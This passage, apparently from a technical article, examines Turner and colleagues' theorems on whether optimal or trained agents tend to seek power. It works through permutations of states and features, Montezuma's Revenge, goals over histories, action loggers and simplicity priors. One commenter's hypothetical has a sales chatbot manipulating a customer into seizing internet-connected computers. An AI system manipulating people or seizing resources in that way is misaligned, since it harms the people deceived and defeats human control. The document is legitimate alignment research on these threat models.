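Permuting the five terminal states is enough, because the rewards of L and R affect neither score. These permutations still include the swap of a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, so the same proof works. Each variant of the prior is determined by which three terminal states share a reward, so there are ten variants, one for each way to choose three states out of five.

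| Terminal states that share a reward | Number of variants | POWER of L | POWER of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three a-states | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two a-states and one b-state | 6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One a-state and both b-states | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

L has more POWER in three variants, R has more in one, and they tie in six. The theorem holds, but the colour prior we started with is the one variant in which R has more. If the a-states are the same colour and goals depend on colour, the other nine variants describe goals that nobody has, so the fact that they favour L overall is no reason to think that L has more POWER here.

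The majority can be larger or smaller in other orbits. The prior with three narrow reward ranges and two wide ones again has ten variants, and L wins nine of them. A single reward function with five different rewards at the terminal states has 120 variants, of which L wins 72 and R wins 48.

Counting variants amounts to weighting them equally, as Turner and colleagues note in a footnote. They add that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. In the colour example, weighting the ten variants equally is equivalent to a new prior in which every set of three terminal states is equally likely to share a reward. Under this prior, L scores 0.675 and R about 0.617. Permuting the terminal states does not change the prior.

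Someone with evidence about which states are alike would use different weights. Suppose they give probability p to the original colour prior and divide the rest equally among the other nine variants. L's lead over R is then (1−p)/12 − p/6, which is positive only if p is below 1/3. A 40% probability that all the a-states share a reward is therefore enough for them to conclude that R has more POWER.

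Turner and colleagues similarly note in their discussion that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than choose one at random from its orbit. They respond that members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. That may be right, but it is a claim about how hard it is to specify goals, and counting permutations can't establish it.

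### Permuting feature weights instead

The same proof works for features. In the colour example, an agent at L can only end up with red, while an agent at R can end up with blue or green. Swapping red and blue turns L's only option into one of R's, so over features, R's options contain a copy of L's. R therefore has at least as much POWER as L for most priors over colour weights.

For instance, suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 1 in some order. Of the six ways to assign them to the colours, two make red the best colour, so they favour L, and the other four favour R. If the weights are independent and identically distributed, permuting them doesn't change their joint distribution, so the theorem implies that R ranks above L, which agrees with their scores of 2/3 and 1/2.

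The permutation argument gives opposite results for the same environment. L wins for most priors when we permute states, and R wins for most priors when we permute colours. Both theorems are correct, but they treat different goals as variants of each other. Swapping a1 with b1 turns a goal that values red into one that values a2 and a3 but not a1, and no set of colour weights produces that goal.

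Merging states has the same effect as using features. Someone who lists the three red exits as a single state would find one option at L and two at R and conclude, without mentioning colours, that R has more POWER for most priors.

Turner and Tadepalli state their theorem for a set Θ of goals (or other parameters) and count only the members of an orbit that lie inside Θ. Their proof requires that whenever a goal in Θ favours the smaller set of options, the permuted goal that favours the larger set is also in Θ. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) keeps this closure requirement when it applies the theorem to trained agents.

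Goals that depend only on colour don't meet the closure requirement for permutations of states. Suppose red is worth 5, blue 3 and green 1. The only way to rearrange these rewards among the five terminal states and still have a colour-based goal is to exchange b1 and b2, and L wins either way. If red is instead worth 1 and the other colours 3 and 5, R wins either way. Permuting states therefore can't show that most colour-based goals favour L, or that most favour R.

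The shape example met Turner's sufficient condition for a symmetry between states to carry over to features, which is that it makes no difference whether we swap first or read off the features first. If φ is the swap of states, ψ is a swap of features and feat(s) is the feature list of state s, the condition is

feat(φ(s)) = ψ(feat(s))

The colour example fails this test. The swap of states takes b1 to a1, so ψ would have to map blue to red. It also takes b2 to a2, so ψ would have to map green to red, but a permutation can't map two colours to the same one.

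The condition also explains the examples with partial correlation. When only the a-states had a shared feature, the feature list of a1 had two non-zero entries, √ρ and √(1−ρ), while that of b1 had a single entry of 1. Permuting features reorders the entries but can't turn one non-zero entry into two, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the ranking could change as ρ grew. If the b-states have their own shared feature with the same value √ρ, we can swap the two shared features and match up the individual ones. The options at L then contain a copy of those at R, so L stayed ahead for every correlation below 1.

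Someone still has to decide what goals can depend on, because passing the test does not show that the features are the right ones. The closure requirement then determines which permutations are legitimate. Permutations of states also appear in an argument about priors that favour short programs. If a permutation is easy to describe, the permuted goal is at most a little more complex than the original.

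### Retargetable decisions

POWER measures what an ideal agent could achieve. Turner and Tadepalli apply the same counting argument to a different quantity, the probability that a decision-making process chooses an outcome from one set instead of another. Their main theorem requires only that we can redirect the process by permuting its parameters. It doesn't refer to POWER or require the process to choose optimally.

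Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The process is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation that turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. It is n-fold retargetable if there are n such permutations, the permuted settings lie inside Θ, and settings produced by different permutations never coincide. The theorem is that, in every orbit, an n-fold retargetable process favours B for at least n times as many settings as it favours A. The proof is again by counting, since each setting that favours A has n settings of its own that favour B.

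Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that has three outcomes. The player can die at once, end up with a cherry, or end up with an apple. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Maximising utility leads to a fruit in four of the six orders, because death has the highest utility in only two.

Other decision rules show a similar pattern, as an appendix by Turner and Tadepalli demonstrates:

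- A process that minimises utility also chooses a fruit in four of the six orders.
- A "Boltzmann-rational" process, which chooses outcomes with probability proportional to the exponential of their utility, is more likely to choose a fruit than death in the same four orders as the maximiser.
- A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to choose a fruit in two orders. In the other four, death and fruit are equally likely.

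The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. For example, if a process takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the number is 1, swapping 1 with any other number redirects it. A process that always chooses death, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli also prove an n-fold result for average optimal values, which strengthens the earlier theorem about POWER. L's three exits contain three copies of the one option at a state with a single exit, so in every orbit at least three times as many priors give L more POWER than that state as give it less. The result gives no such improvement for L against R, because L's three exits have room for only one complete copy of R's pair. They conjecture that when there are three outcomes against two, the larger set is more likely to be optimal at least 3/2 times as often as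 the smaller one.

Results about decisions, like those about POWER, depend on what we permute. Turner and Tadepalli describe a starting position with five moves, in which the player dies unless they choose "down". If rewards attach to the moves, most permutations favour one of the four that kill the player. Most permutations favour staying alive, and therefore "down", if rewards attach to what happens later. A tendency to survive follows only if the decision-making process is retargetable across long-term outcomes.

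### Montezuma's Revenge

The longest worked example in Turner and Tadepalli's paper is about whether a player in Montezuma's Revenge will leave the first room. It covers a perfect planner and two kinds of reward, then learning algorithms of varying ability. Turner and Tadepalli call parts of the analysis semi-formal. They draw conclusions about where the player goes but don't compute a POWER score for any room.

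The simplest case lets the reward be any function of the screen at step 1,000. Far more of these screens require leaving the first room than can occur without leaving it, because leaving opens up new rooms, scores and inventories. If there are at least n times as many, at least n times as many reward functions in every orbit favour leaving as favour staying. As with independent-state priors, the size of the effect depends on treating every distinct screen as a separate possible goal.

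When the reward depends only on four item weights, the ratio is much smaller. A player who stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. A player who leaves can finish with nothing or with only a sword, only a torch, or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each other item's weight in turn gives three copies of the first room's options. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that a perfect planner favours leaving under at least three times as many weight settings as staying.

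If any item other than the key has a positive weight, the planner can gain by leaving to get it. So it has a reason to stay only when the key alone has a positive weight. If exactly one of the four weights is positive, that weight belongs to the key in a quarter of the permutations and to another item in three quarters, which gives the ratio of three to one.

If all the weights are negative, the best inventory is an empty one, which the player can have in any room. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the planner breaks ties by choosing at random among the best screens, and most screens with an empty inventory are outside the first room. The planner therefore usually leaves, but in this case only because of the tie-breaking rule. If the rule instead kept the player in place unless moving earned more reward, the player would stay in the first room.

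For real learning algorithms, which don't have access to every outcome, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. By swapping the weights of the key and the sword, they show that an algorithm able to explore the neighbouring rooms is retargetable out of the first room when all weights are positive and different.

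The argument fails for an algorithm that can't find the other items. In experiments published in 2015, deep Q-networks (DQN), an early deep reinforcement learning method, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, which means they never picked up even the first key. Turner and Tadepalli infer that changing the item weights would have made no difference. DQN would have received zero reward throughout training whatever the items were worth, so no permutation of the weights could have produced a policy that left the room, even where leaving was optimal.

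When every weight is zero, permuting the weights leaves them unchanged, whatever the algorithm. If training without a reward signal produces a policy that stays in the first room, no permutation can change this. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude the all-zero case from their analysis of learned policies.

They place Go-Explore at the other extreme. This 2021 algorithm remembers promising positions, returns to them to explore further, and can solve the game. They expect it to be more retargetable than DQN because it can discover more of the available items. The comparison shows how the same reward weights can have different effects depending on what a learner can find.

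Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this contrast that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. Another of their examples shows that capability alone is not enough to produce such agents. If the only reward is for remaining in the starting position, any reasonable algorithm learns to stay there. A strong algorithm, unlike a weak one, would also learn to finish the game if someone moved the reward to the final screen. But it leaves the first room only if someone chooses a reward that makes leaving worthwhile.

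## Rewards over outcomes and histories

Many goals concern something other than an agent's current state, such as how a game ends or everything that happened along the way. Turner extended the permutation results to such goals. In the same environment, the tendency to keep options open can become overwhelming or disappear, depending on how much detail goals can be sensitive to.

### What counts as an outcome

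In *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021), Turner leaves the meaning of "outcome" to the context. Outcomes could be states of the world, whole histories of the universe, or one of several fruits. Four different things can play this role:

- A terminal state, such as the death, cherry and apple of the simplified Pac-Man.
- A lottery, which is a probability distribution over results. Strictly speaking, the agent chooses the lottery and the outcome is whatever it yields.
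- An observation history, which is the complete sequence of what the agent observes from start to finish.
- An action-observation history, which also includes every action the agent took.

Observation histories and action-observation histories differ when the choice of action makes no visible difference. If two buttons have the same effect on the screen, pressing one instead of the other changes the action-observation history but not the observation history.

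These meanings can be combined. In Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of trained agents, the training process turns each setting of the reward weights into a probability distribution over policies. This gives a distribution over whole trajectories, which is a lottery over histories.

When goals are about outcomes, each goal is a utility function that assigns a numerical utility to each outcome, so a reward prior is a probability distribution over utility functions.

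### Choosing among lotteries

Suppose there are d possible outcomes. We can write a lottery as a list x of d probabilities and a utility function as a list u of d numbers. The expected utility of the lottery is

x·u = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + x_d u_d

In Turner's restatement, the permutation theorems apply to any agent that picks from a finite set of lotteries to maximise expected utility. The environment doesn't have to be an MDP or fully observable.

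MDPs are a special case. Once we remove the initial visit and rescale as in the definition of POWER, a visit distribution becomes a lottery over states. It gives the probability that the agent is in each state at a random future step, where step t is drawn with probability proportional to γᵗ. POWER is then the best expected utility among the available lotteries for each reward function, averaged over the prior.

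The n-fold counting result also applies to sets of lotteries. If one set contains n non-overlapping copies of another, the larger set is at least as good under at least n/(n+1) of the variants of any utility function.

Randomness can still prevent a match, and then a state with access to more outcomes need not have more POWER. Suppose a state offers two moves, each leading with equal probability to one of two terminal states, with a different pair for each move. The agent could end up in any of four terminal states, compared with three from L and two from R. But under independent uniform rewards, the state's POWER is 37/60, or about 0.62, which is less than R's 2/3. Each move's expected reward is the average of two rewards, which makes extreme values rarer, so the agent gains less by choosing between the moves.

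Turner also restates the results in terms of preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM) proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and its unit. *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* shows that relabelling the outcomes in such a preference ordering relabels the utilities in the same way. The share of variants that favour keeping options open is therefore the same for the preference ordering as for its utility function.

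This works for optimality but not for POWER, because POWER depends on the unit of utility, which a preference ordering doesn't fix. Someone who starts from preferences must therefore choose a scale for each ordering before averaging.

### Flipping pixels

Turner's main example is an agent that watches a black-and-white image of n × n pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions don't affect what it observes. If it flips any other pixel first, it keeps control until the end.

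Suppose the image is 100 × 100, so the agent has 10,000 actions at each step. After flipping pixel 1, only one observation history is possible. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has 49 free choices left, which can produce 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ different histories, because every flip is visible in the next image. We can swap the single death history with any of them, so for every utility function over observation histories, at least 10¹⁹⁶ variants strictly favour flipping pixel 2 for each one that strictly favours flipping pixel 1.

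The same method applies when the agent loses only part of its control. If flipping pixel 1 instead left the agent able to flip just two of the pixels, it would still have 2⁴⁹, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, histories to choose from. The histories available after flipping pixel 2 contain about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that set. (Turner rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴ and gives 10¹⁸².)

Turner compares different kinds of goals using a 2 × 2 image with four actions. The surviving agent then has 4⁴⁹ observation histories, or about 3 × 10²⁹. For state rewards, he models the environment as an MDP whose states record the image, the time step and whether the agent is alive. The final images are terminal states, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the terminal state matters. Death leads to one terminal state, while survival can lead to 16 by Turner's count, one for each possible image.

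When rewards are defined over action-observation histories, the dead agent also has many options. It can still choose among four actions at each of the remaining 49 steps, and each sequence of choices makes a different history, even though its actions never affect the image.

| What goals depend on | Options after "death" | Options after survival | Variants favouring survival, per variant favouring death |
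|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 1 | 16 | at least 16 |
| Observation history | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | at least 4⁴⁹ |
| Action-observation history | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | exactly 1 |

Turner's count of 16 is too high if the agent must flip exactly one pixel at every step. The number of black pixels then alternates between odd and even, so only 8 of the images can appear at the last step. The ratio would be 8, which is still tiny compared with 4⁴⁹.

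Turner describes the tendency as moderate for state rewards, strong for observation histories and absent for action-observation histories. "Moderate" fits the small image better than the large one. With 100 × 100 pixels, a surviving agent can end the episode with any of about 10¹³³ images, so even goals that depend only on the final image favour survival by a huge margin.

### Why more detail first helps and then hurts

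Adding detail to the outcomes can split one option into several, which matters when it splits more options on one side than on the other. If goals can depend on the whole sequence of images and not just the last one, the survivor's 16 options become 4⁴⁹, because many routes lead to each final image. The dead agent still has only one option, because its image can change in only one way.

Adding the actions has the opposite effect. The survivor's images already show which pixels it flipped, so recording the actions gives it no new options. The dead agent's one observation history splits into 4⁴⁹ action-observation histories. The ratio therefore goes from 16 to 4⁴⁹, and then to 1 once the actions are included.

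Adding detail that splits every option equally leaves the ratio of options unchanged. In the three-and-two example, suppose the agent can choose between two versions of each terminal state. L then has six options and R has four, and under independent uniform rewards a far-sighted agent still prefers L with probability 3/5. If only b1 and b2 have two versions, R has four options and L has three, so the POWER ranking reverses, with 4/5 for R and 3/4 for L.

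The very large ratios compare how many goals favour each action, and the average best utility changes much less. With an independent uniform utility for each option, the average best utility after survival is 16/17, or about 0.94, for terminal states and almost exactly 1 for observation histories. After death it is 1/2 in both cases. It rises to almost 1 only when goals can depend on actions, because a dead agent can then nearly always find an action sequence with high utility.

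The same reversal follows from the closure requirement that a permuted goal still belong to the set of goals under consideration. A goal over observation histories is a goal over action-observation histories that ignores the actions, so it gives all 4⁴⁹ of the dead agent's action sequences the same utility. Exchanging the utilities of the dead and surviving branches generally gives the dead agent's sequences different utilities, so the new goal no longer ignores actions. When goals can depend only on observations, the closure requirement therefore rules out the exchange that produced an even split.

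Adding the agent's actions to a realistic utility function would not be enough to solve the problem of power-seeking, because a utility function that could depend on actions need not do so. The even split holds across all the permuted variants of each function, most of which reward arbitrary sequences of actions. Turner says that the resulting optimal behaviour tends to look like "random twitching". *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* also concludes that we learn nothing about what an agent will do from knowing that it has consistent preferences over action-observation histories.

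Another commenter described a chess experiment that shows the counting effect in practice. The programs searched ahead as usual but assigned a random value to each position they reached. Programs that searched deeper consistently beat shallower ones. They also tended to choose moves that left them more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions at the end is more likely to contain the most extreme random value. If every chess position had the same number of legal moves and every sequence of moves led to a separately valued position, random values would not favor mobility.

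### An agent whose actions are always logged

The online commenter Ofer argued that the same thing can happen to rewards over states, simply because the list of states is too detailed. Ofer's example is an action logger, which records all the agent's past actions in the state and has no other effect.

Recording even one action changes the three-and-two example. Suppose every state has three actions. At L, they lead to a1, a2 and a3. At R, the first two lead to b1 and the third leads to b2. If each terminal state also records the action that led to it, b1 splits into two states, so R has three terminal states. If every terminal state then draws an independent uniform reward, L and R both have a POWER of 3/4. The agent at R can't do anything new in the world, but it can now choose between two records of how it reached b1.

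With a complete log, two different action sequences can never lead to the same state, so the graph of states is a tree. If the environment is deterministic and every state allows the same number of actions, the tree has the same number of branches at every state. The tree of possible futures then has the same shape from every state, so all states have the same POWER under the independent-state prior.

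With three actions, POWER is at least 3/4 everywhere, because an agent that takes the best of the three next rewards at each step averages 3/4. This includes b1, where POWER was previously 1/2. The agent still cannot leave b1, but every action adds an entry to the log and so leads to a new state with a new reward.

Turner and colleagues define POWER for finite lists of states, but a log that grows forever makes the list infinite. Ofer therefore also considered a finite tree, in which the process ends after a fixed number of steps and the agent stays in its final state forever. States whose logs have the same length then have equal POWER. This is enough for Ofer's argument, because all the actions available in a state lead to logs of the same length and therefore to equal POWER.

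Ofer didn't think this required an unusual model. A student might describe every action in a blog that nobody reads, and someone might include the blog in the state. More generally, if the state lists the position of every atom, different action sequences may always lead to different states. In a deterministic world whose laws can be run backwards, the whole past can be worked out from the present state, except for which action was chosen when several would have had identical effects. Turner agreed that such a world is equivalent to the action-observation case if the state is fully observable, but added that the tendency can survive when the agent sees only part of the state.

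They also discussed a security camera whose recordings are part of the state. Turner thought this differed importantly from the action logger because an agent can't influence what the camera records once it has been destroyed, so the usual reasons for avoiding death apply. The action logger keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been "literally blown up". Ofer replied with the example of an agent whose robot body is locked in a small box. The agent can still lead the world into different states by rearranging the inside of the box, but for practical purposes it might as well be dead.

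### Transporting the prior

Turner's main answer was that adding the log need not change the prior. One can carry the independent-state prior of the original model over to the model with the log, so that each reward function still describes the same goal. Every reward function in this transported prior ignores the log, and each action is as likely to be optimal as before.

POWER stays the same too. Let a logged state be a pair (s, h), where s is the original state and h is the log, and let the transported reward be

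R′(s, h) = R(s)

An agent in the new model can consult the log when choosing its actions, but doing so can't improve its results, because future rewards and transitions depend only on s. Its optimal value is therefore the same at (s, h) as at s:

V*′((s, h), γ) = V*(s, γ)

This holds for every reward function, so it also holds for the average. Subtracting R(s) and rescaling gives the original POWER. In the small example, both copies of b1 now always have the same reward, so R is back to 2/3 and L remains at 3/4.

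Under the transported prior, rewards are no longer independent across the logged states, since the rewards of all logged versions of the same original state are perfectly correlated. In effect, the original states have become features of the logged states, and rewards can't depend on the log.

Ofer's calculation applies the rule "draw an independent reward for every listed state" again to the longer list instead of transporting the original prior. This produces a different prior with different goals, so POWER changes, whereas transporting the prior would leave it unchanged. "The independent-state prior" thus refers to one particular prior only once we fix the list of states.

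Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ. Adding the log changes the graph so that the agent can never return to an earlier state, which means the result doesn't apply directly. But under the transported prior, the two locations have the same scores as before, so they still obey the bound.

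A prior can always be transported to a more detailed model in this way, but not always back again. For example, the goal "press the first button on every third step" is a reward function over logged states, but the original states don't contain enough information to express it. Someone who holds the fresh independent prior can therefore object that removing the log leaves out goals that an agent might have. Transporting a prior preserves the judgement in it but doesn't show that the judgement was right.

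### What Ofer and Turner still disagreed about

They agreed that all actions lead to equal POWER under the fresh independent prior, but disagreed about whether this means that the logged environment has no instrumental convergence.

Turner and colleagues quote Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which refers to "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Ofer argued that if the thesis applies to some environment, it should still apply after someone adds a record that affects nothing, and that a tiny part of the environment should not change what most objectives favour.

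Turner considered the size of the log irrelevant. The log lets reward functions depend on every past action, so it is easy to write a reward function that makes any chosen sequence of actions optimal. Unstructured goals over the logged states do not favour any type of action, and Turner concluded that there is no instrumental convergence in this case.

In another of Ofer's examples, a chatbot sells things to a customer in a world described atom by atom, and its messages keep appearing in that world whatever happens. Ofer argued that the best message might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the world's internet-connected computers to secure more payments. Turner replied that this describes one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most reward functions. Nothing in this world can increase or reduce the agent's ability to write messages,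 so the environment has the same structure as one in which the agent writes a string of text at each step. If most goals favoured taking over the world under the first description, they would have to favour particular strings under the second, which Turner considered absurd.

This argument works for a prior that treats all strings alike. But changing the description preserves optimal behaviour only if we translate the prior too. Suppose the original prior favours goals about money or other things in the customer's world. Translated into goals about strings, it gives extra weight to strings that have the relevant effects. Most of its weight could reasonably favour the same few strings, although someone who saw only the strings might have no idea why.

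One account of instrumental convergence supports Ofer's view of the log, but only by assuming that goals concern distant things. Turner's *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who argues that an agent can control many nearby things, but only a few of them affect anything far away. Agents that want to control distant things will therefore compete for the same few, such as the resources in a strategy game. An inert log has no effect on anything distant, so adding it would make no difference to agents with such goals. Neither the list of states nor the transitions can establish that goals concern distant things.

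Both Ofer and Turner expected the goals of real systems to have more structure than independent rewards over logged states. Ofer wanted each reward function's weight to reflect the chance that some real AI system would have it as a goal, which would favour simple functions. Turner thought such a prior might restore instrumental convergence as a first approximation. He also rejected the idea that the states can be listed arbitrarily, arguing that an agent's actual inputs and actions determine the model.

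## Rewards weighted by description length

Ofer wanted a reward prior to favour simple goals, meaning those with short descriptions. "One point for each dot eaten" fits on one line, while a separate random reward for every game screen requires an enormous table. Another commenter on Turner's posts asked whether the results about keeping options open would still hold under a prior over short descriptions.

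A simplicity prior gives some probability to every computable reward function, and more to those with shorter programs. It doesn't require a list of features in advance. But the probabilities depend on the choice of programming language, and that choice can change which of two states has more POWER.

### Programs that compute rewards

Let U be a universal machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other computer if its program begins with suitable instructions. Choosing U is like choosing a programming language. Each program is a string of bits that takes the label of a state and returns a reward. The Kolmogorov complexity of a reward function R, written K_U(R), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes R on U.

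*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the idea with Python. A two-line program can print zeros forever, while printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes a few more lines, so the first sequence is simpler when measured in Python.

The simplicity prior adds up the weights of all the programs that compute a reward function:

P_U(R) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that compute R

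P_U(R) is the chance that U computes R if coin flips supply its program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate, and P_U(R) stays within a constant factor of 2^(−K_U(R)). No program may be the beginning of another, which lets U detect where a program ends and keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Dividing by that total gives a probability distribution.

Rewards have to be bounded because some very short programs return enormous numbers, which would make the average value under this prior infinite. All rewards below lie between 0 and 1.

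No algorithm can calculate K_U for every reward function. As Neth explains, one can instead search for short programs for a fixed time and use the shortest one found. Computing POWER this way requires choosing a time limit as well as a machine.

### Turner's lower bound

In 2021 Turner used the permutation argument against the hope that only complicated reward functions favour power, so that anyone who specifies a reasonably simple goal is safe. Turner compared the situation to Minesweeper. Suppose that for every tile, either that tile or its mirror image across the diagonal hides a mine. Given a program that picks a safe tile, we can add an instruction to swap the two coordinates and get a program that picks a mine and is only a few bits longer.

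The bound for reward functions works the same way. In the three-and-two example, a reward function is power-seeking if moving to L is strictly optimal and non-power-seeking if moving to R is strictly optimal. Let φ be the swap from the permutation theorem, which exchanges L with R, a1 with b1 and a2 with b2.

1. By the same reasoning as in that theorem's proof, φ turns every non-power-seeking function into a power-seeking one.
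2. Take any program for a non-power-seeking function. Put in front of it an instruction that describes φ and tells U to apply it. The result is a program for the permuted function.
3. The instruction takes K_U(φ) + O(1) bits, where O(1) stands for a fixed overhead that depends on U but not on the reward function. The permuted function therefore has at least 2^(−(K_U(φ)+O(1))) times the probability of the original.
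4. The swap keeps different functions different, so we can add up these probabilities.

The sum gives Turner's bound:

P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^(−(K_U(φ)+O(1))) · P(non-power-seeking)

If the instruction takes 15 bits, the factor is 1/32,768. If every reward function strictly favoured one move or the other, the bound would guarantee that power-seeking functions have at least 1/32,769 of the probability, or about 0.003%.

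Many reward functions favour neither move, and some of them are very short. One commenter overlooked this when trying to draw a further conclusion from the 15 bits. The commenter reasoned that if the simplest reward function is at least 20 bits simpler than the simplest one that reflects human values, then the simplest power-seeking function is at least 5 bits simpler too. Turner liked the idea but pointed out that the simplest function is probably a constant. Permuting a constant function doesn't change it, so every action remains optimal. The argument therefore has to start from the simplest function that favours some action over another.

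The bound relies on a short swap existing and does not depend on how many more options L has, so a similar argument works in the opposite direction. If a goal rewards exactly one terminal state and favours L, swapping that state (a1, a2 or a3) with b1 produces a goal that favours R. If each swap takes at most c bits to describe, such goals that favour R have at least 2^(−c)/3 times the probability of those that favour L. When the swaps are short, both sides therefore have a non-negligible share of the probability, and either share can be the larger.

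Turner's bound is about which action is optimal, so it does not rank states by POWER. The same steps do give an inequality for POWER when rewards are not negative, because an agent at L can do at least as well after the swap as an agent at R could before it:

POWER(L) ≥ 2^(−(K_U(φ)+O(1))) · POWER(R)

With 15 bits, this only rules out R having more than 32,768 times as much POWER as L.

### The cost of describing the environment

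The constant in the bound depends on the environment, though Turner originally wrote that it didn't. A short program could find φ by trying every permutation of the states and checking each for the required property, but the check uses the environment's transitions, and their description counts towards the program's length. If inputs didn't count, every string would have a short description, because a short program can produce any string by copying its input. Turner's post now gives the corrected bound, which gets weaker as the environment gets more complex.

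Ofer estimated that the description and the check would take far more than 100 bits, even for a very simple environment. At 100 bits, the factor is already smaller than 10⁻³⁰.

Writing out the permutation sometimes takes fewer bits. Five terminal states have 120 permutations, so 7 bits are enough to specify one. Specifying a permutation of a thousand states takes about 8,500 bits, unless the environment has a regularity that shortens the description. On a symmetrical grid, for instance, "reflect left to right" is enough for a grid of any size.

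We could also measure description length on a machine that already has the environment in memory. The search for φ would then take a fixed number of bits, as Turner first claimed. But that machine gives a different prior, in which goals such as "reach the state with the most exits" also have short descriptions.

### How loose the bound is

Turner expected the true probability of power-seeking functions to exceed the bound by several orders of magnitude. The bound counts only power-seeking functions produced by applying one permutation to a non-power-seeking function. It ignores all other ways to compute them, including many other permutations that would also work. For any reward function, at least half of all permutations turn it into one that favours the larger set of options or is indifferent, and Turner thought it implausible that all of these permutations were complex.

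Adding more permutations helps only up to a point, as Ofer noted. A program needs about log₂ N bits on average to single out one of N permutations, which reduces the weight of each permuted function by a factor of N. The N contributions then add up to about as much as one unreduced contribution. More generally, the weights of all the instructions for applying permutations sum to at most 1, so this method cannot show that power-seeking functions have more probability than non-power-seeking ones.

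One can also reach power-seeking functions without permuting anything. A short instruction can make U read one more bit for each state and use those bits as the rewards. When coin flips supply the program, these rewards are independent and each is 0 or 1. Every simplicity prior therefore contains an independent-state prior as a component. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the instruction, which has to include the number of states but not the transitions. For a complicated environment with a moderate number of states, this can give a much better bound than Turner's.

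In the three-and-two example, a far-sighted agent strictly prefers L under 7/32 of these coin-flip goals and R under 3/32, and is indifferent under the rest. So power-seeking goals get at least 7/32 of the component's weight. But the rest of the simplicity prior can still favour R strongly enough to outweigh this.

According to Turner, one can't prove that power-seeking functions are more probable, because some universal machines make non-power-seeking functions especially easy to express. Turner added that if the bound were close to tight, the *permuted* simplicity prior would favour power-seeking with extremely high probability. That permuted prior is itself the simplicity prior of a machine that runs each program as U does and then applies φ to the result.

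### Two codes for five goals

A prior over five goals is enough to show how much the choice of machine matters. Each goal gives a reward of 1 at one terminal state and 0 everywhere else. A prefix code assigns each goal a string of bits, such as 0, 10, 110, 1110 and 1111, so that no string is the beginning of another. A goal whose string has n bits gets probability 2^(−n).

| Goal | Length in code A | Probability in code A | Length in code B | Probability in code B |
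|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Reach a2 | 4 | 1/16 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Reach a3 | 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Reach b1 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Reach b2 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/16 |

An agent collects a reward of 1 per step if its goal is within reach and 0 otherwise, so the POWER of a state is the total probability of the goals reachable from it. Under code A, L has a POWER of 1/4 and R has 3/4. Under code B, L has 7/8 and R has 1/8. The order reverses even though no goal's length differs by more than 3 bits between the codes. For a far-sighted agent, the probability that moving to L is optimal also rises from 1/4 under code A to 7/8 under code B.

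The restriction to five goals can be dropped. The LessWrong post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* describes universal machines on which nearly all of the shortest programs compute the same function. For example, suppose a machine computes "reach b1" unless its program starts with ten zeros, in which case it skips the zeros and runs the rest as U would. This machine is still universal, because it can run everything that U can, but "reach b1" has a probability of at least 1023/1024. Over all computable reward functions with values between 0 and 1, R has a POWER of at least 1023/1024, and L has at most 1/1024.

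The post came out of work on a model in which training selects a value function that passes some imperfect test. If at least one function that passes would be catastrophic to optimise and at least one would be harmless, the choice of universal machine can make catastrophe almost certain or almost impossible.

### The invariance theorem

The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

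|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

To prove it, take the shortest program for x on V and put an interpreter for V, written for U, in front of it. This gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the machines exchanged, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

For long strings this is a strong result. If c is 1,000 bits and x takes a billion bits to describe, the description lengths on the two machines differ by at most about one part in a million. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexity per symbol converges to the same value on both, but if we fix a sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference between its complexities on them "can be literally anything".

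POWER depends on the weights of particular reward functions, and an additive constant in description length becomes a multiplicative constant in probability. If no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^c, the ratio of L's POWER to R's can change by a factor of up to 4^c, because L's score may rise while R's falls. In the five-goal example c is 3, so the ratio could change by a factor of up to 64, and it actually changes by a factor of 21, from 1/3 to 7. The ranking of two states is certain to stay the same when the machine changes only if one state has more than 4^c times as much POWER as the other. An interpreter of 125 bytes makes c equal to 1,000, and few pairs of states differ in POWER by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰⁰.

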